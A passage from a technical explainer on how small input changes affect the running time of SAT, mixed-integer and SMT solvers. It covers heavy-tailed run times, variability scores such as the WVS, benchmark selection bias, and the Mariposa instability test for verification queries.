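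A SAT solver's branching scores can also spread a difference, because they depend on earlier conflicts. In the rule that Samar and colleagues analyse, the solver multiplies every variable's score by a decay factor δ after each conflict, then adds 1 to the score of each variable in the newly learned clause. Variables in the latest clause score at least 1. If δ is below one half, any other variable scores at most δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ), which is less than 1. Their solver restarts after every conflict, so with such a δ it must branch on variables from the latest clause until all of them are set. One different conflict is enough to redirect the search immediately.

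A larger decay factor makes past conflicts count for longer. With δ = 0.95, older conflicts can together contribute up to 19 points, so they can outweigh the latest one. A single different conflict has less immediate effect, but its influence takes about 14 further conflicts to fall by half.

### Heavy-tailed running times

In *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000) measured how much tie-breaking choices can change the length of a run. They replaced the fixed tie-breaking rule in several backtracking solvers with a random one and ran each solver repeatedly on the same problem, usually 10,000 times. Where exact ties were rare, they also treated scores close to the best as ties. The solvers remained exact, so every run would eventually have reached an answer.

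One problem was to complete an 11-by-11 table, with 30% of its cells already filled, so that each of 11 symbols appears once in every row and column. Half of the runs needed at most one backtrack, but 0.5% had not finished after 100,000 backtracks. On a school timetabling problem, 80% of the runs finished within 1,000 backtracks, while 5% had not finished after a million.

In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are so common that the mean or variance may be infinite. The definition that Gomes and colleagues use is that, for large x, the probability of a value above x is close to

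P(X > x) = Cx^(−α)

where C is a positive constant and α lies between 0 and 2. The variance is infinite throughout this range, and the mean is infinite too if α is 1 or less. They estimated α at 0.47 for the table and 0.22 for the timetable, and all eight of their published estimates were below 1. As they added more runs of the table problem, the average kept jumping, while the median settled quickly at 1.

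Their explanation is that a few variables matter much more than the rest. Gomes and Walsh report in *Randomness and Structure* that in one planning problem with nearly 7,000 variables, once just 12 were set correctly, the solver's routine deductions settled everything else. A run that sets such variables correctly early on is short. But if it makes an early mistake and then branches on unimportant variables, it can spend a very long time in a part of the tree with no solution, much as plain backtracking does with the 20 irrelevant variables.

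*Formal models of heavy-tailed behavior in combinatorial search* (Chen, Gomes and Selman, 2001) introduced abstract models of tree search that produce heavy tails. To illustrate, suppose a run has probability 0.4 × 0.6ⁱ of going i levels deep into a part of the tree that contains no solution. Each level doubles the work, so the run takes 2ⁱ steps. Deeper mistakes are rarer but take longer.

| Levels (i) | Steps | Chance of exactly this cost | Chance of at least this cost | Contribution to the mean |
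| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 40% | 100% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 2 | 24% | 60% | 0.48 |
| 2 | 4 | 14.4% | 36% | 0.58 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.1% | 7.8% | 1.0 |
| 9 | 512 | 0.40% | 1.0% | 2.1 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.0015% | 0.0037% | 15.3 |

The median run takes 2 steps, and about one run in a hundred takes 512 or more. Level i contributes 0.4 × 1.2ⁱ steps to the mean. This contribution grows without limit as i increases, so the mean is infinite.

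Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that real search trees are finite, so the mean run length is finite too, but it can still be useless for planning. If no run in the model could exceed 2³⁰ steps, the mean would be about 710 while the median stayed at 2. Nearly all of that mean would come from runs rarer than one in a thousand, so averaging 1,000 test runs would usually give a much lower figure.

Gomes, Fernández and colleagues (2005), in *Statistical Regimes Across Constrainedness Regions*, tested this explanation by recording how deep their solvers went into parts of the tree without a solution. They proved that if the probability of depth N is proportional to e^(−bN) and the search effort grows as kᴺ, then the tail of the running time is at least as heavy as a power law with α = b/ln k. For two small random problems, the recorded depths and search effort predicted α values of 0.26 and 0.44,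 and direct estimates from the running times gave 0.27 and 0.44.

The same study found that heavy tails disappear as problems become more tightly constrained, because all the runs become long. The 2000 experiments also found no heavy tails on problems without a solution. This matters for program verification, where a formula without a solution is often the desired result. Even without a heavy tail, however, running times can vary a good deal.

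Better solvers reduce the problem but don't necessarily eliminate it. On a logistics problem, Gomes and colleagues estimated α at 0.36 for Satz and 0.67 for Relsat, which learns from conflicts and jumps back past irrelevant decisions. A higher α means a lighter tail, but both values imply an infinite mean. In a more recent experiment, Krüger and colleagues gave the clause-learning solver Glucose extra clauses that already followed from the formula. On a surprising number of formulas, these additions made the average run much longer. The running times fitted a mixture of Weibull distributions, which can have long tails but always have a finite mean.

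Search guided by neural networks can also have heavy-tailed run times. *Left Heavy Tails and the Effectiveness of the Policy and Value Networks* (2022) reports them for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a maze. It also reports the reverse pattern on very hard puzzles, where most runs hit the search limit and a few finished quickly.

These experiments used random choices, but they are also relevant to deterministic solvers. A solver with a fixed tie-breaking rule produces one run for each ordering of the input, and that run may be short or extremely long. Gomes and colleagues note that renaming the variables makes some problems easy that were once thought exceptionally hard. The difficulty came from the combination of the problem and the solver's rules, so restarting a long run with different choices often helps.

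### Comparison with chaos in physics

Chaotic systems, such as the weather, also follow fixed rules and respond strongly to small changes. Two almost identical starting states move apart at a roughly exponential rate until they have little in common. Similarly, a trivial difference at the start of a solver's run can lead to a completely different path, which is hard to predict without running the solver.

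A solver makes discrete choices, so a small change to its input may leave every choice as it was, or it may flip one at the first node and immediately send the search elsewhere. In a chaotic system such as the weather, a small difference grows gradually, so better measurements extend the forecast. If errors in a weather model double every two days, halving the initial error gains about two days. More precise measurement wouldn't help with a solver, because the overseer already has the exact input file. A reproducible solver can also repeat the whole run, whereas nobody can restart the weather from exactly the same state.

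Unlike chaotic motion, which can continue indefinitely and whose paths need not meet again, an exact solver's search is finite, and its finished runs should agree on the optimal value. Many chaotic systems, however, have steady long-run averages, which is why people can describe a region's climate without being able to forecast its weather a month ahead. For a heavy-tailed search, a practical number of runs may not be enough to establish an average.

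Some of a solver's sensitive points are also easier to locate. A developer can log every tie, or count the variables with a reduced cost close to zero. Adegbindin and colleagues use such a count, with a threshold of 10⁻⁶, to find where alternative bases may exist. The count is only a rough guide, because some of those variables can't change without violating a constraint, and others lead to a basis with much the same fractional variables.

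## Measuring sensitivity in mixed-integer programming solvers

Counting ties and near-zero reduced costs shows where a search might take a different path, but not how much the run's length would change. Measuring that requires solving the same problem many times in equivalent forms and comparing the runs.

### Running the measurement

The tester fixes the machine, solver version, number of threads and every other setting, as for a replay test, then changes only the seed or the order of the variables and constraints between runs. SCIP and Gurobi both have a seed setting, and SCIP can also shuffle the variables and constraints itself.

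For each run, the tester records the running time, the number of nodes explored, the number of iterations of the linear-programming routine and the final gap. The gap is the difference between the best solution found and the best bound proved, usually given as a percentage. In the utility example, the solver at one point had found a plan costing 24 and proved that no plan could cost less than 20, a gap of 20% of the bound. When the solver proves its answer optimal, the final gap is zero, to within a small tolerance.

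The CPLEX command "tools runseeds" measures this sensitivity by solving a model with different seeds, 30 by default. In the sample log in IBM's *Evaluating variability*, 11 of the 30 runs proved an optimum within the 8-second limit, the fastest in 0.14 seconds without branching. The other 19 runs ran out of time without finding any solution. CPLEX's summary gives an average of 3.74 seconds, but this covers only the runs that finished and would badly mislead anyone who used it to plan a schedule. It also helps to record a deterministic clock, because the unfinished runs did between 3,621 and 4,607 ticks of work in the same 8 seconds.

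How much a solver's running time varies depends on what is changed between runs. In FICO slides on benchmarking, Berthold (2019) compares three kinds of change. Shuffling all the rows and columns of the constraint matrix produces a wide spread of times, but it also slows the solver on average and causes more cache misses, in which the processor has to fetch data from slower memory. Changing the seed produces less spread and doesn't affect the average. A cyclic shift, which moves a block of rows or columns from one end of the list to the other and keeps the rest in order, produces a wide spread without changing the average.

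Gurobi gives a small example of such shifts on glass4, a model that comes with the solver. Repeatedly moving the first constraint to the end produced versions that took between 4.00 and 45.77 seconds to solve. Solving the unchanged file with five different seeds took between 8.79 and 47.46 seconds. Both tests included the original file with seed 0, which took 19.58 seconds in one and 19.51 in the other, so timing noise on that machine was probably tiny by comparison.

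### The variability score

In their MIPLIB 2010 paper, Koch and colleagues summarized the runs of each problem in a single number. Lodi and Tramontani define this variability score as the standard deviation of the running times divided by their mean:

VS = √( Σ(Xⱼ − X̄)² / N ) / X̄

Here X₁ to X_N are the times of the N runs, and X̄ is their mean. Dividing by X̄ lets testers compare a problem that takes seconds with one that takes hours.

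Suppose five runs take 10, 12, 11, 9 and 300 seconds. Their mean is 68.4 seconds. The squared differences from the mean add up to 67,053.2, and dividing by five gives 13,410.6. The square root of that, 115.8 seconds, is the standard deviation, and dividing it by the mean gives a score of 1.69. The first four runs alone would score 0.11. Some software divides by N − 1 instead of N, which would raise the five-run score to 1.89, so a tester should state which formula they used.

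The score cannot exceed √(N − 1), where N is the number of runs, and it approaches this limit when one run takes far longer than all the others together. The limit is 2 for five runs and almost 10 for 100 runs, so comparing scores from different numbers of runs is risky.

Time limits distort the score more seriously. With a limit of 60 seconds, the tester would record the last run as 60 instead of 300, and the score would fall to 0.97 even though the solver had behaved no differently. With a limit of 5 seconds, the solver would fail to finish any run. The tester would record 5 each time, and the score would be zero, the same as for a perfectly stable problem.

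### The Weighted Variability Score

Adegbindin and colleagues designed the Weighted Variability Score (WVS) to handle time limits, measure more than running time, and keep a few extreme runs from dominating the score. It combines running time as a fraction of the limit, final gap (capped at 100%), number of iterations and number of nodes. Times below one second count as one second. A run that hits the limit gets a time value of 1, but its gap, iterations and nodes can still distinguish it from other unfinished runs.

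For each measurement, they calculate a modified version of the variability score, the MCV. If μ is the mean of the runs and s their standard deviation, then

MCV = √( Σ wⱼ(xⱼ − μ)² / (μ² Σ wⱼ) )

where wⱼ = 1/(1 + zⱼ²) and zⱼ = (xⱼ − μ)/s. The weight wⱼ shrinks as a run gets further from the mean. In the example above, the 300-second run lies two standard deviations above the mean and gets a weight of 0.2, while the other four get about 0.8 each. The result is 1.16 instead of 1.69. The full score is

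WVS = 0.65 MCV(time) + 0.05 MCV(gap) + 0.20 MCV(iterations) + 0.10 MCV(nodes)

Adegbindin and colleagues chose these four weights by trying many combinations on 388 problems that they had run with both SCIP and Gurobi. They looked for combinations under which the two solvers' scores seldom differed by more than 0.20, and picked one of several that did about equally well. The weights therefore don't reflect how much a delay or a poor solution would matter to a user.

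The WVS is a reasonable way to rank benchmark problems by how erratic they are, but an overseer should not read it as a measure of risk. The table shows both scores for four invented sets of 100 runs. Each run has a four-hour limit, and unfinished runs count as four hours.

| Outcome of 100 runs | Variability score | MCV for time | Runs that miss the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99 take 10 seconds, 1 hits the limit | 9.30 | 1.32 | 1% |
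| 50 take 10 seconds, 50 hit the limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 1 takes 10 seconds, 99 hit the limit | 0.10 | 0.01 | 99% |
| All hit the limit | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Both scores fall as the solver becomes less likely to finish. The other parts of the WVS may still reflect differences between unfinished runs, but they account for only 35% of the weight. An operator with a deadline also needs the last column.

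### Large spreads and steady averages

Koch and colleagues used SCIP to solve 100 random orderings of each of 67 MIPLIB 2010 problems. According to Lodi and Tramontani, all 67 showed some variation. The slowest run took 1.29 times as long as the fastest on the least variable problem, and 915 times as long on the most variable.

The running time of the commercial solver Xpress also varies widely on individual problems. Berthold reports that, across ten random orders, it varied by more than a factor of 2 on 118 of 240 problems and by more than a factor of 10 on 30. In the most extreme case, one order took 0.02 seconds and another hit the time limit. Over the whole MIPLIB 2017 set, however, the best and worst orders differed by only 4%, because unusually fast and slow runs on different problems largely cancelled out.

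Lodi and Tramontani found the same contrast when they ran CPLEX 12.5 with two seeds on 3,121 models. The search took a different path on 2,264 of them. One seed was at least 10% faster on 581 models and at least 10% slower on 588, and the overall averages differed by no more than 1%. The gap was larger on the 236 hard models, where at least one run took 1,000 seconds or more. On these, the second seed was 8% slower on average and hit the time or memory limit 35 times, compared with 17 for the first.

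Software vendors usually quote averages over a large benchmark set, which makes sense for comparing solvers. A grid operator, however, solves one model or a family of similar ones, and does not benefit from faster runs on other people's problems. Berthold describes a version upgrade that made one solver about 30% faster on average over 87 problems, but about 40% of the problems got slower, some by up to a factor of 4. The new version might therefore miss a deadline that the old one met comfortably.

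### A hundred runs on each of 1,009 problems

In the largest of these studies, Adegbindin and colleagues ran SCIP 100 times on each of 1,009 problems from MIPLIB 2017. Each run had a new seed and order and a four-hour limit, as already described for neos-2624317-amur. All runs used identical rented machines with background tasks switched off.

The WVS was low for many problems and high for a minority, giving the distribution a long right tail. In separate work on LP relaxations, Adegbindin and colleagues reported a median score of 0.213 over 130 problems with a two-hour limit. Another 20 problems, which they had picked for variability or for features such as degeneracy and symmetry, scored between 0.32 and 1.27.

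Some of the stable problems are probably stable only in the sense of the table's last row. *To Race or Not to Race?* (Adegbindin, Dietrich and Pender, 2026) reports the outcomes of 101,615 SCIP runs on 1,017 MIPLIB 2017 problems, also with a four-hour limit. Only 42,877 runs proved an optimum, and 56,452 ran out of time. On 113 of the 994 problems analysed further, SCIP reached a proof in time with some seeds but not with others. On the rest, the seed made no difference to whether the solver finished, although it may have changed how long a successful run took.

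Testing with several seeds is most informative on those 113 problems. A single run on them produced a proof 47% of the time, and at least one of four runs did so 71% of the time. Over all 994 problems, the figures were 43% and 46%.

A problem's size does not predict its variability well. Some small, quick problems had high scores, and some large, slow ones had low scores because all their runs were similar. The dispersion of LP iterations had a correlation of 0.86 with that of running time, but the dispersion of the gap and of the node count was less closely related to it. Adegbindin and colleagues also trained a model to predict the score from features of the problem and the start of the search.

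Scores from MIPLIB 2010 were also available for 38 of the problems. The rank correlation between the old score and the WVS was 0.675 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation), despite new hardware and a much newer version of SCIP. Some individual problems still changed substantially. The plain variability score of binkar10_1 fell from 0.50 to 0.21, while that of ns1208400 rose from 0.70 to 1.22. An old measurement can suggest which models need attention, but it can't replace a new one after an upgrade.

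Agreement between solvers was weaker, with a rank correlation of 0.403 between SCIP's and Gurobi's scores on the 388 problems that both ran. Some of the variability therefore seems to depend on the problem and some on the solver. The correlation is hard to interpret, though, because the weights in the WVS were the ones that made the two solvers' scores agree on these same problems, which may inflate it. The SCIP runs also changed both the seed and the order, while the Gurobi runs changed only the seed, which would tend to lower the correlation.

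Adegbindin and colleagues also sorted the 388 problems into those with high and low scores on each solver, and most were low on both. Their definition of "high" as the top fifth for each solver guaranteed this, since 60% of the problems would have been low on both even if the two high groups had not overlapped. The problems that were stable with one solver and erratic with the other are more informative, because an operator with such a problem might gain a lot by switching solvers.

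MIPLIB 2017 listed the problem neos-5045105-creuse as open, meaning that nobody had yet proved a solution optimal. Two of the 100 SCIP runs did so, one in 123 seconds and 15,517 nodes, the other in 10,424 seconds and 3,172,681 nodes. At this success rate, someone who tried ten seeds would have about an 82% chance of seeing only failures, and after seeing them would probably conclude that SCIP could not solve the problem in four hours.

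This success barely affects the WVS because the score gives little weight to rare runs far from the mean, even though the two successful runs were the important ones here. If the other 98 runs all reached the time limit, the MCV for time is about 0.02, which looks like near-perfect stability.

### Problems picked because they went badly

Variability can also make a useless change look like an improvement. Fischetti and Monaci's redundant constraint seemed to speed up CPLEX in eight of nine trials, and the nine time ratios average about 0.85, an apparent speed-up of 15%. They had kept only the 38 problems on which the original run needed more than 10,000 nodes and more than 100 seconds. Some of those problems are always hard, but others were selected only because the original run was unlucky, and on these almost any change was likely to help.

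A simplified example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose every problem takes either 10 or 1,000 seconds, with equal probability, and each reordering draws the time again at random. If a tester keeps only the problems that took more than 100 seconds, every original time in the set is 1,000 seconds. After a reordering, half of these problems take 10 seconds. The geometric mean, the usual average for such comparisons, falls from 1,000 seconds to 100, so the reordering seems to have made the solver ten times faster.

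The tester can correct this by treating both versions alike and keeping every problem on which either run took more than 100 seconds. The set then also includes problems that slowed from 10 seconds to 1,000, so the gains and losses balance and the apparent speed-up disappears.

Lodi and Tramontani show that choosing test models by how long one version of a solver takes can make a useful feature look harmful. They switched off zero-half cuts, a family of cutting planes, in CPLEX and compared solving times on more than 3,000 models. Among the 243 models that took at least one of the two versions 1,000 seconds or more, the solver was 23% slower without the cuts. Among the 207 that took the default version 1,000 seconds or more, it appeared to be 18% faster without them. This second selection excluded 35 of the 85 models on which switching off the cuts did harm, but none of the 69 on which it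 helped.

An overseer can be misled in the same way outside research. Several schedules arrive late one month, so a supplier changes a solver setting, reruns the late cases and reports that most now finish on time. A new seed alone might have produced the same improvement. A fair test would also rerun the cases that finished on time, or run the late cases under the old setting with several new seeds.

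Comparing single runs can mislead. In 2012 a user of the open-source solver CBC asked why a newer version took twice as long on a timber-harvesting model. Fischetti (2012), in *randomization in MIPs*, ran the newer version 99 times overnight with different seeds and got times from 79 to 1,817 seconds. Given that spread, a factor of two between two single runs is no evidence that either version is better. Fischetti let the solver take its seeds from the clock, which is enough to show the spread, but setting them explicitly would also let a tester replay the slowest run.

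### How many seeds, and what to report

Gurobi advises using more than one seed and, in general, as many as is practical. For an overseer, the number should depend on how often the system may miss its deadline. If none of n independent runs misses it, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true miss rate is about 3/n. The exact limits are 26% for 10 runs, 9.5% for 30 and 3% for 100. Ten seeds are enough to find out whether a model is highly erratic, but far too few to support a claim that it will finish on time 99 times in 100.

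Small samples also give imprecise proportions when some runs are unsuccessful. In IBM's sample log, 11 successes in 30 runs are compatible with a true success rate from about 20% to 56%. For neos-5045105-creuse, two successes in 100 runs are compatible with a rate from about 0.2% to 7%.

The slowest run is an even less reliable figure. Adegbindin and colleagues' work on LP relaxations includes two sets of default SCIP runs on the problem neos-574665. The largest search tree had 11.8 million nodes in the set of 92 runs and 24.1 million in the set of 100. A tester who needs an upper figure can use a high percentile instead. The slowest of 59 independent runs has a 95% chance of being at or above the 95th percentile of the running time, in which case at most one future run in 20 on the same problem should take longer.

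Because hard models take a long time to run, Adegbindin and colleagues suggest doing more runs on problems that look variable and fewer on the rest. This is sensible for benchmarks but needs care for a safety claim, because a problem that times out on one seed in 50 will usually look stable in the first ten runs. The tester should also fix the list of seeds before starting. Xpress's developers change their seeds after each release, which makes it harder to tune the solver to a familiar set, even by accident.

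A report on such a test should include:

- the solver version, settings, machine, time and memory limits, and list of seeds
- the number of runs that finished, and what the others had found when they stopped
- the median and a high percentile of the running time, preferably with a plot of all the runs
- any problems or runs left out, with the reason

Lodi and Tramontani recommend comparing solvers with geometric means and rank-based statistics because outliers affect them less. An operator with a deadline cares about those outliers, so the report also needs the high percentile and the number of unfinished runs. A plot of the runs can also correct a false impression from one lucky run. In an example from Gurobi, one setting of the MIPFocus parameter produced the fastest single run, but another had a much lower median time and less spread.

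Berthold recommends comparing two solver versions with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for running times and the McNemar test for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether the solver finished. The McNemar test uses only the problems on which the two versions disagree. In their 2026 paper on racing, Adegbindin and colleagues tested a scheme that starts extra runs on selected problems. It proved optimality on 77 of 130 problems, against 73 for ordinary single runs. All four disagreements favoured the new scheme, but four fair coin tosses would all land the same way one time in eight. On two of those four problems, the scheme started no extra runs and only repeated the ordinary run with the same seed, which this time finished before the deadline.

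Testers often use different seeds as a substitute for inputs they don't have. Berthold notes that customers very often supply only one example of their problem, and that changing the seed or order can imitate the solver's behaviour on other examples from the same application. The imitation is incomplete because tomorrow's demand figures may make the problem itself harder, and reordering today's model won't show that. An operator who has kept old models and has time for 100 runs would usually learn more from running ten seeds on each of ten days' models than from running 100 seeds on one.

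## Measuring sensitivity in logic solvers and planners

The organisers of the 2003 SAT Competition, which compares the speed of SAT solvers, shuffled the test formulas by renumbering the variables, reordering the clauses and swapping true and false for some variables. A shuffled formula has a solution exactly when the original has one, yet the same solver sometimes took a very different amount of time on the two. *The Effect of Scrambling CNFs* (Biere and Heule, 2019) reports that solvers did worse on shuffled formulas in a 2004 follow-up, and that the competition later stopped shuffling them.

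One possible reason is that the original numbering reflects the structure of the problem. A program that generates a formula may number the problem's inputs first and its own helper variables later. A solver that branches on the lowest-numbered variables first will then start with the inputs, which is often a good choice, and shuffling the numbers removes this advantage.

### Shuffling SAT formulas

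Audemard and Simon (2008), in *Experimenting with Small Changes in Conflict-Driven Clause Learning Algorithms*, tested how much shuffling formulas affects a solver's performance. They ran MiniSat on formulas from a 2006 contest, with a limit of 900 seconds, and it solved 55 of them in their original order. When they shuffled each formula 50 times and kept the fastest run, MiniSat solved 69.

Comparing the two totals is unfair because one allows a single attempt and the other allows 50. A formula that MiniSat can solve in one shuffle out of 20 has a 92% chance of counting as solved in the second total. The gap of 14 formulas shows how much a lucky order can help. Audemard and Simon estimate that a single shuffle has about a one in four chance of doing better than the original order, which they consider too high if the original order carried important structure.

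In *Exploring Predictability of SAT/SMT Solvers*, Brummayer, Oe and Stump (2010) proposed judging solvers on predictability as well as speed. They measured predictability as the standard deviation of solving times over variants of one formula, which shows how stable the times are rather than how well anyone can forecast a run. They argue that users might accept a somewhat slower solver if its times varied less. Long delays are a problem, but a result that arrives far too quickly can also make engineers suspect an error elsewhere in their work.

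Researchers tested five solvers on 13 industrial formulas of easy to medium difficulty, with 50 variants for each of seven kinds of change. A literal is a variable or its negation, such as "x1" or "not x2".

| Change to the formula | Keeps the meaning? | Spread of solving times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reorder literals within clauses | Yes | Small |
| Reorder clauses | Yes | Larger |
| Rename variables | Yes | Similar to reordering clauses |
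| Reorder literals and clauses | Yes | Similar to reordering clauses |
| Make all three changes | Yes | Similar to reordering clauses |
| Make all three, and replace a literal in about 0.01% of clauses | Not always | Similar for most formulas, larger for a few |
| Make all three, and add or drop a literal in a few short clauses | Not always | Smaller, and the formulas became easier |

Either renaming the variables or reordering the clauses was therefore enough to expose most of the sensitivity on these formulas. The bottom row shows that altering a tiny fraction of the clauses changed how hard the formulas were. Testing only equivalent variants, such as shuffled copies of the originals, would not have revealed this.

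Biere and Heule ran a much larger experiment, with seven leading solvers, 849 competition formulas and a limit of 5,000 seconds. They used 20 versions of each formula, counting the original, and the 118,860 runs took more than 12 years of processor time. They also wanted to shuffle formulas by different amounts. Their program gives the item at position i in a list of n items a random number dᵢ between 0 and 1, then sorts the list by

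i + w × n × dᵢ

If w is zero, the order stays the same. With 1,000 variables and w = 0.01, a variable can move past at most nine of those ahead of it. Larger values of w mix the list more thoroughly.

Shuffling changed the solvers' scores but had little effect on their ranking. On the 350 formulas from 2017, the solver Maple LCM Dist came first in all 20 versions. It solved 208 formulas in their original order and about 204 on average. Glucose 4.1 solved 171 in the original order and 181 after a moderate shuffle of the clauses. Biere and Heule point out that many papers present ten extra solved formulas as evidence that a new technique works. They recommend comparing the new technique with the old version of the solver run on several random shuffles, since shuffling alone can produce the same gain.

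The ranking was less stable on 299 application formulas from 2016. In the original order, CaDiCaL solved 154 formulas and Maple LCM Dist solved 152, but over all 20 versions CaDiCaL averaged 145.8 and Maple LCM Dist 147.1. All seven solvers averaged below their original scores. Biere and Heule suggest that developers may have tuned their solvers on these well-known files, but accept that it could be a coincidence. A supplier's results on a public benchmark may be too optimistic for the same reason, so an overseer should also ask for results on shuffled files.

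As with MIP solvers, the total number of problems solved can stay steady while results on individual problems change greatly. A solver that solves 180 formulas both before and after a shuffle may now solve 15 that it previously failed on and fail on 15 that it previously solved.

### The Mariposa test for SMT solvers

Program verification tools send formulas, known as queries, to an SMT solver, and a query succeeds when the solver proves that it has no solution. The solver can also return "unknown" or run out of time. The developer then can't tell whether the program is wrong or the solver failed to find the proof.

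*Robustness Testing of Intermediate Verifiers* (Chen and Furia, 2018) describes a correct program of five declarations in Boogie, a language that many verification tools use as an intermediate step. The order of declarations has no meaning in Boogie, but the Boogie verifier, which sends its queries to Microsoft's SMT solver Z3, succeeded with only 60 of the 120 possible orders. Chen discovered the problem during a live demonstration. Chen and Furia found no simple rule that predicts which orders work.

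Another tool, Why3, verified all 120 versions with Z3 as its solver, so the way Boogie writes its queries seems to be part of the cause. Chen and Furia also generated equivalent variants of 135 programs, most of them much larger. For 16 of the programs, Boogie verified the original but failed on at least one variant.

Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023), in *Mariposa*, turned this kind of experiment into a standard test. For one query and one version of a solver, it works as follows:

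1. Make 60 variants by shuffling the query's assertions (the statements it contains), 60 by renaming its symbols and 60 by changing the solver's seed.
2. Run the solver on each variant, with a limit of 60 seconds. Count a proof as a success, and "unknown" or a timeout as a failure.
3. Label the query separately for each kind of change. It is unsolvable if the true success rate is below 5%, stable if the rate is at least 95%, and unstable in between. If the 60 runs can't settle the matter with 95% confidence, it is inconclusive.
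4. Combine the three labels. Ignore any that are inconclusive, unless all three are. If the others agree, keep their label, and if they disagree, call the query unstable.

An extra rule covers queries that only need slightly more time. If a query's successful runs average 48 seconds or more, a few timeouts at 60 seconds are weak evidence of instability, so the test does not label the query unstable.

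Sixty runs are enough to label a query stable if they all succeed. A query with a true success rate of exactly 95% would pass all 60 with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or about 0.046, and a lower rate would make this even less likely. The tester can therefore be just over 95% confident that the rate is at least 95%. Similarly, 60 failures show with the same confidence that the rate is below 5%.

A query can be labeled "stable" even if one variant in 20 fails, and the way the test combines labels can hide more failures. Suppose five of the 60 shuffled variants fail. That is too many to show that the success rate is at least 95%, but too few to show that it is lower, so the shuffling result is inconclusive. If every renamed and reseeded variant succeeds, the test ignores the shuffling result and labels the query stable. An overseer should ask for the number of failures as well as the label.

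### Results from six verification projects

Zhou and colleagues applied Mariposa to 17,043 queries from six finished projects, using eight versions of Z3. With version 4.12.1, the newest at the time, 2.6% of the queries were unstable. The share differed widely between projects.

| Project | Verification tool | Queries | Unstable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Komodo, a security monitor | Dafny | 2,054 | 103 (5.0%) |
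| Komodo, partial rewrite | Serval | 773 | 4 (0.5%) |
| VeriBetrKV, a storage system | Dafny | 5,325 | 155 (2.9%) |
| VeriBetrKV, revised version | Dafny, modified | 5,600 | 175 (3.1%) |
| DICE*, a secure start-up protocol | F* | 1,536 | 12 (0.8%) |
| vWasm, a compiler | F* | 1,755 | 4 (0.2%) |

Serval restricts developers to a simpler logic, which may explain the low figure for the second version of Komodo. vWasm's developers worked hard to make their queries stable, for example by switching off the solver's nonlinear arithmetic and limiting statements about all values of a variable. *Instability Track for SMT-COMP* (Shah, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites a later figure of 1% for projects written with Verus, a verification tool for the Rust language.

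Even a few per cent of unstable queries can cause trouble, because a program passes verification only if all its queries succeed. If an edit changes the wording of 20 unstable queries, each with an independent 90% chance of success, the chance that all 20 succeed is only 12%. A developer would have to investigate any failure, even though it would be a false alarm. Instability may be more common during development, because the study used finished versions of the projects, from which developers had probably removed the worst cases.

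Some verification queries in Mariposa are sensitive even though every success there is a proof that no solution exists. Gomes and colleagues, by contrast, found no heavy tails on problems without a solution. The difference may come from statements about all values of a variable, which are common in verification queries and require the solver to choose particular values to try. Shah and colleagues believe that the solver quickly returns "unknown" when it tries too few values and runs out of time when it tries too many.

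Queries were often less stable in newer versions of Z3. Between versions 4.8.5 and 4.8.8, 285 queries went from stable to unstable. Zhou and colleagues searched the 1,453 code changes between the two versions for the one that destabilized each query. Two changes, which together added 26 lines of code and deleted 5, accounted for 192 of the 285 queries. Both affected how Z3 orders the alternatives in an "or" statement. Z3's developers independently identified the same two changes and have since merged a fix. An operator therefore can't judge the risk of a solver upgrade from the size of the update.

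The kind of variant also affects which unstable queries a test finds. Of the 103 unstable queries in the Dafny version of Komodo, 38 (36.9%) appeared only under shuffling, 7 (6.8%) only under renaming and 4 (3.9%) only under reseeding. A test that only changed seeds would have missed at least 45 of the 103. Dafny and F* both originally offered reseeding as their way to look for instability, although Dafny has since added shuffling and renaming.

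In two of the Dafny projects, raising the time limit from 60 to 150 seconds let Z3 solve more of the hardest queries, but the share of unstable queries stayed about the same.

The results may not apply to solvers other than Z3, because the tools generate queries designed for Z3. Zhou and colleagues converted the Komodo queries for another solver, cvc5, but cvc5 solved only about 14% of them.

### The dispute over causes

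Researchers disagree about how much of this instability can be removed. Many attribute it to the difficulty of the search, in which solvers must rely on rules of thumb and a small change in the input can turn a good guess into a bad one. *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification* (Evans, Hansen and Shorter, 2026) explains instability this way.

Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2025), in *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, accept that some instability may be unavoidable in general, but conjecture that most of what users of verification tools experience comes from ordinary engineering problems. They studied 11 unstable queries in detail and found a fixable cause for every one. Six came from bugs in Z3, two from unsuitable settings, and three from wrong expectations about how Z3 works.

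One of the unsuitable settings affected a proof about powers of two, including 2⁶⁴ and 2³². Z3 works out such a power by applying the rule 2ⁿ = 2 × 2ⁿ⁻¹ repeatedly, but Dafny set a limit that stopped it after 32 steps. If Z3 had already worked out 2³², it could get from 2⁶⁴ down to 2³² and reuse the earlier steps. If it started with 2⁶⁴, it reached the limit and returned "unknown". The seed affected which power Z3 worked out first, and therefore whether the proof succeeded. Doubling the limit made the proof succeed in either order.

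A small query shows Z3 working as designed, but in a way that surprised the people who built tools on it. The first statement is "A(0) or B(0)", and the second is "for every x, neither A(x) nor B(x) is true". They obviously contradict each other, but the query restricts Z3 to applying the second statement only to values of x for which A(x) comes up. If Z3 starts by making A(0) true, it applies the second statement to 0 and finds the contradiction. If it starts by making B(0) true, the first statement already holds, so Z3 treats A(0) as irrelevant, never applies the second statement, and returns "unknown". When Cebeci and colleagues made Z3 choose between these starting points at random, it found the contradiction half the time.

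Cebeci and colleagues found a fixable cause in all 11 unstable queries they studied, but they did not choose the queries systematically. Four came from early versions of TPot, a verification tool that Cebeci had helped to develop, four came from bug reports or messages from other developers, and three were among the simpler queries in Mariposa's collection. People tend to report a query when they think it ought to work, which favours cases with a fixable cause. The study shows that such causes exist in a widely used solver, but not how common they are. The same result from a random sample of 11 would have implied, with 95% confidence, that at least 76% of unstable queries have a fixable cause. Each query took several days to diagnose, after months of training, so repeating the exercise on hundreds of queries would be difficult.

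The follow-up *A Deeper Look at Depth* (Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence by examining Z3's rule for when to stop applying statements about all values. Z3 gives each term a depth, which is 0 for terms in the original query and increases with each step needed to reach a new term. It does not take any step that would exceed a set depth limit.

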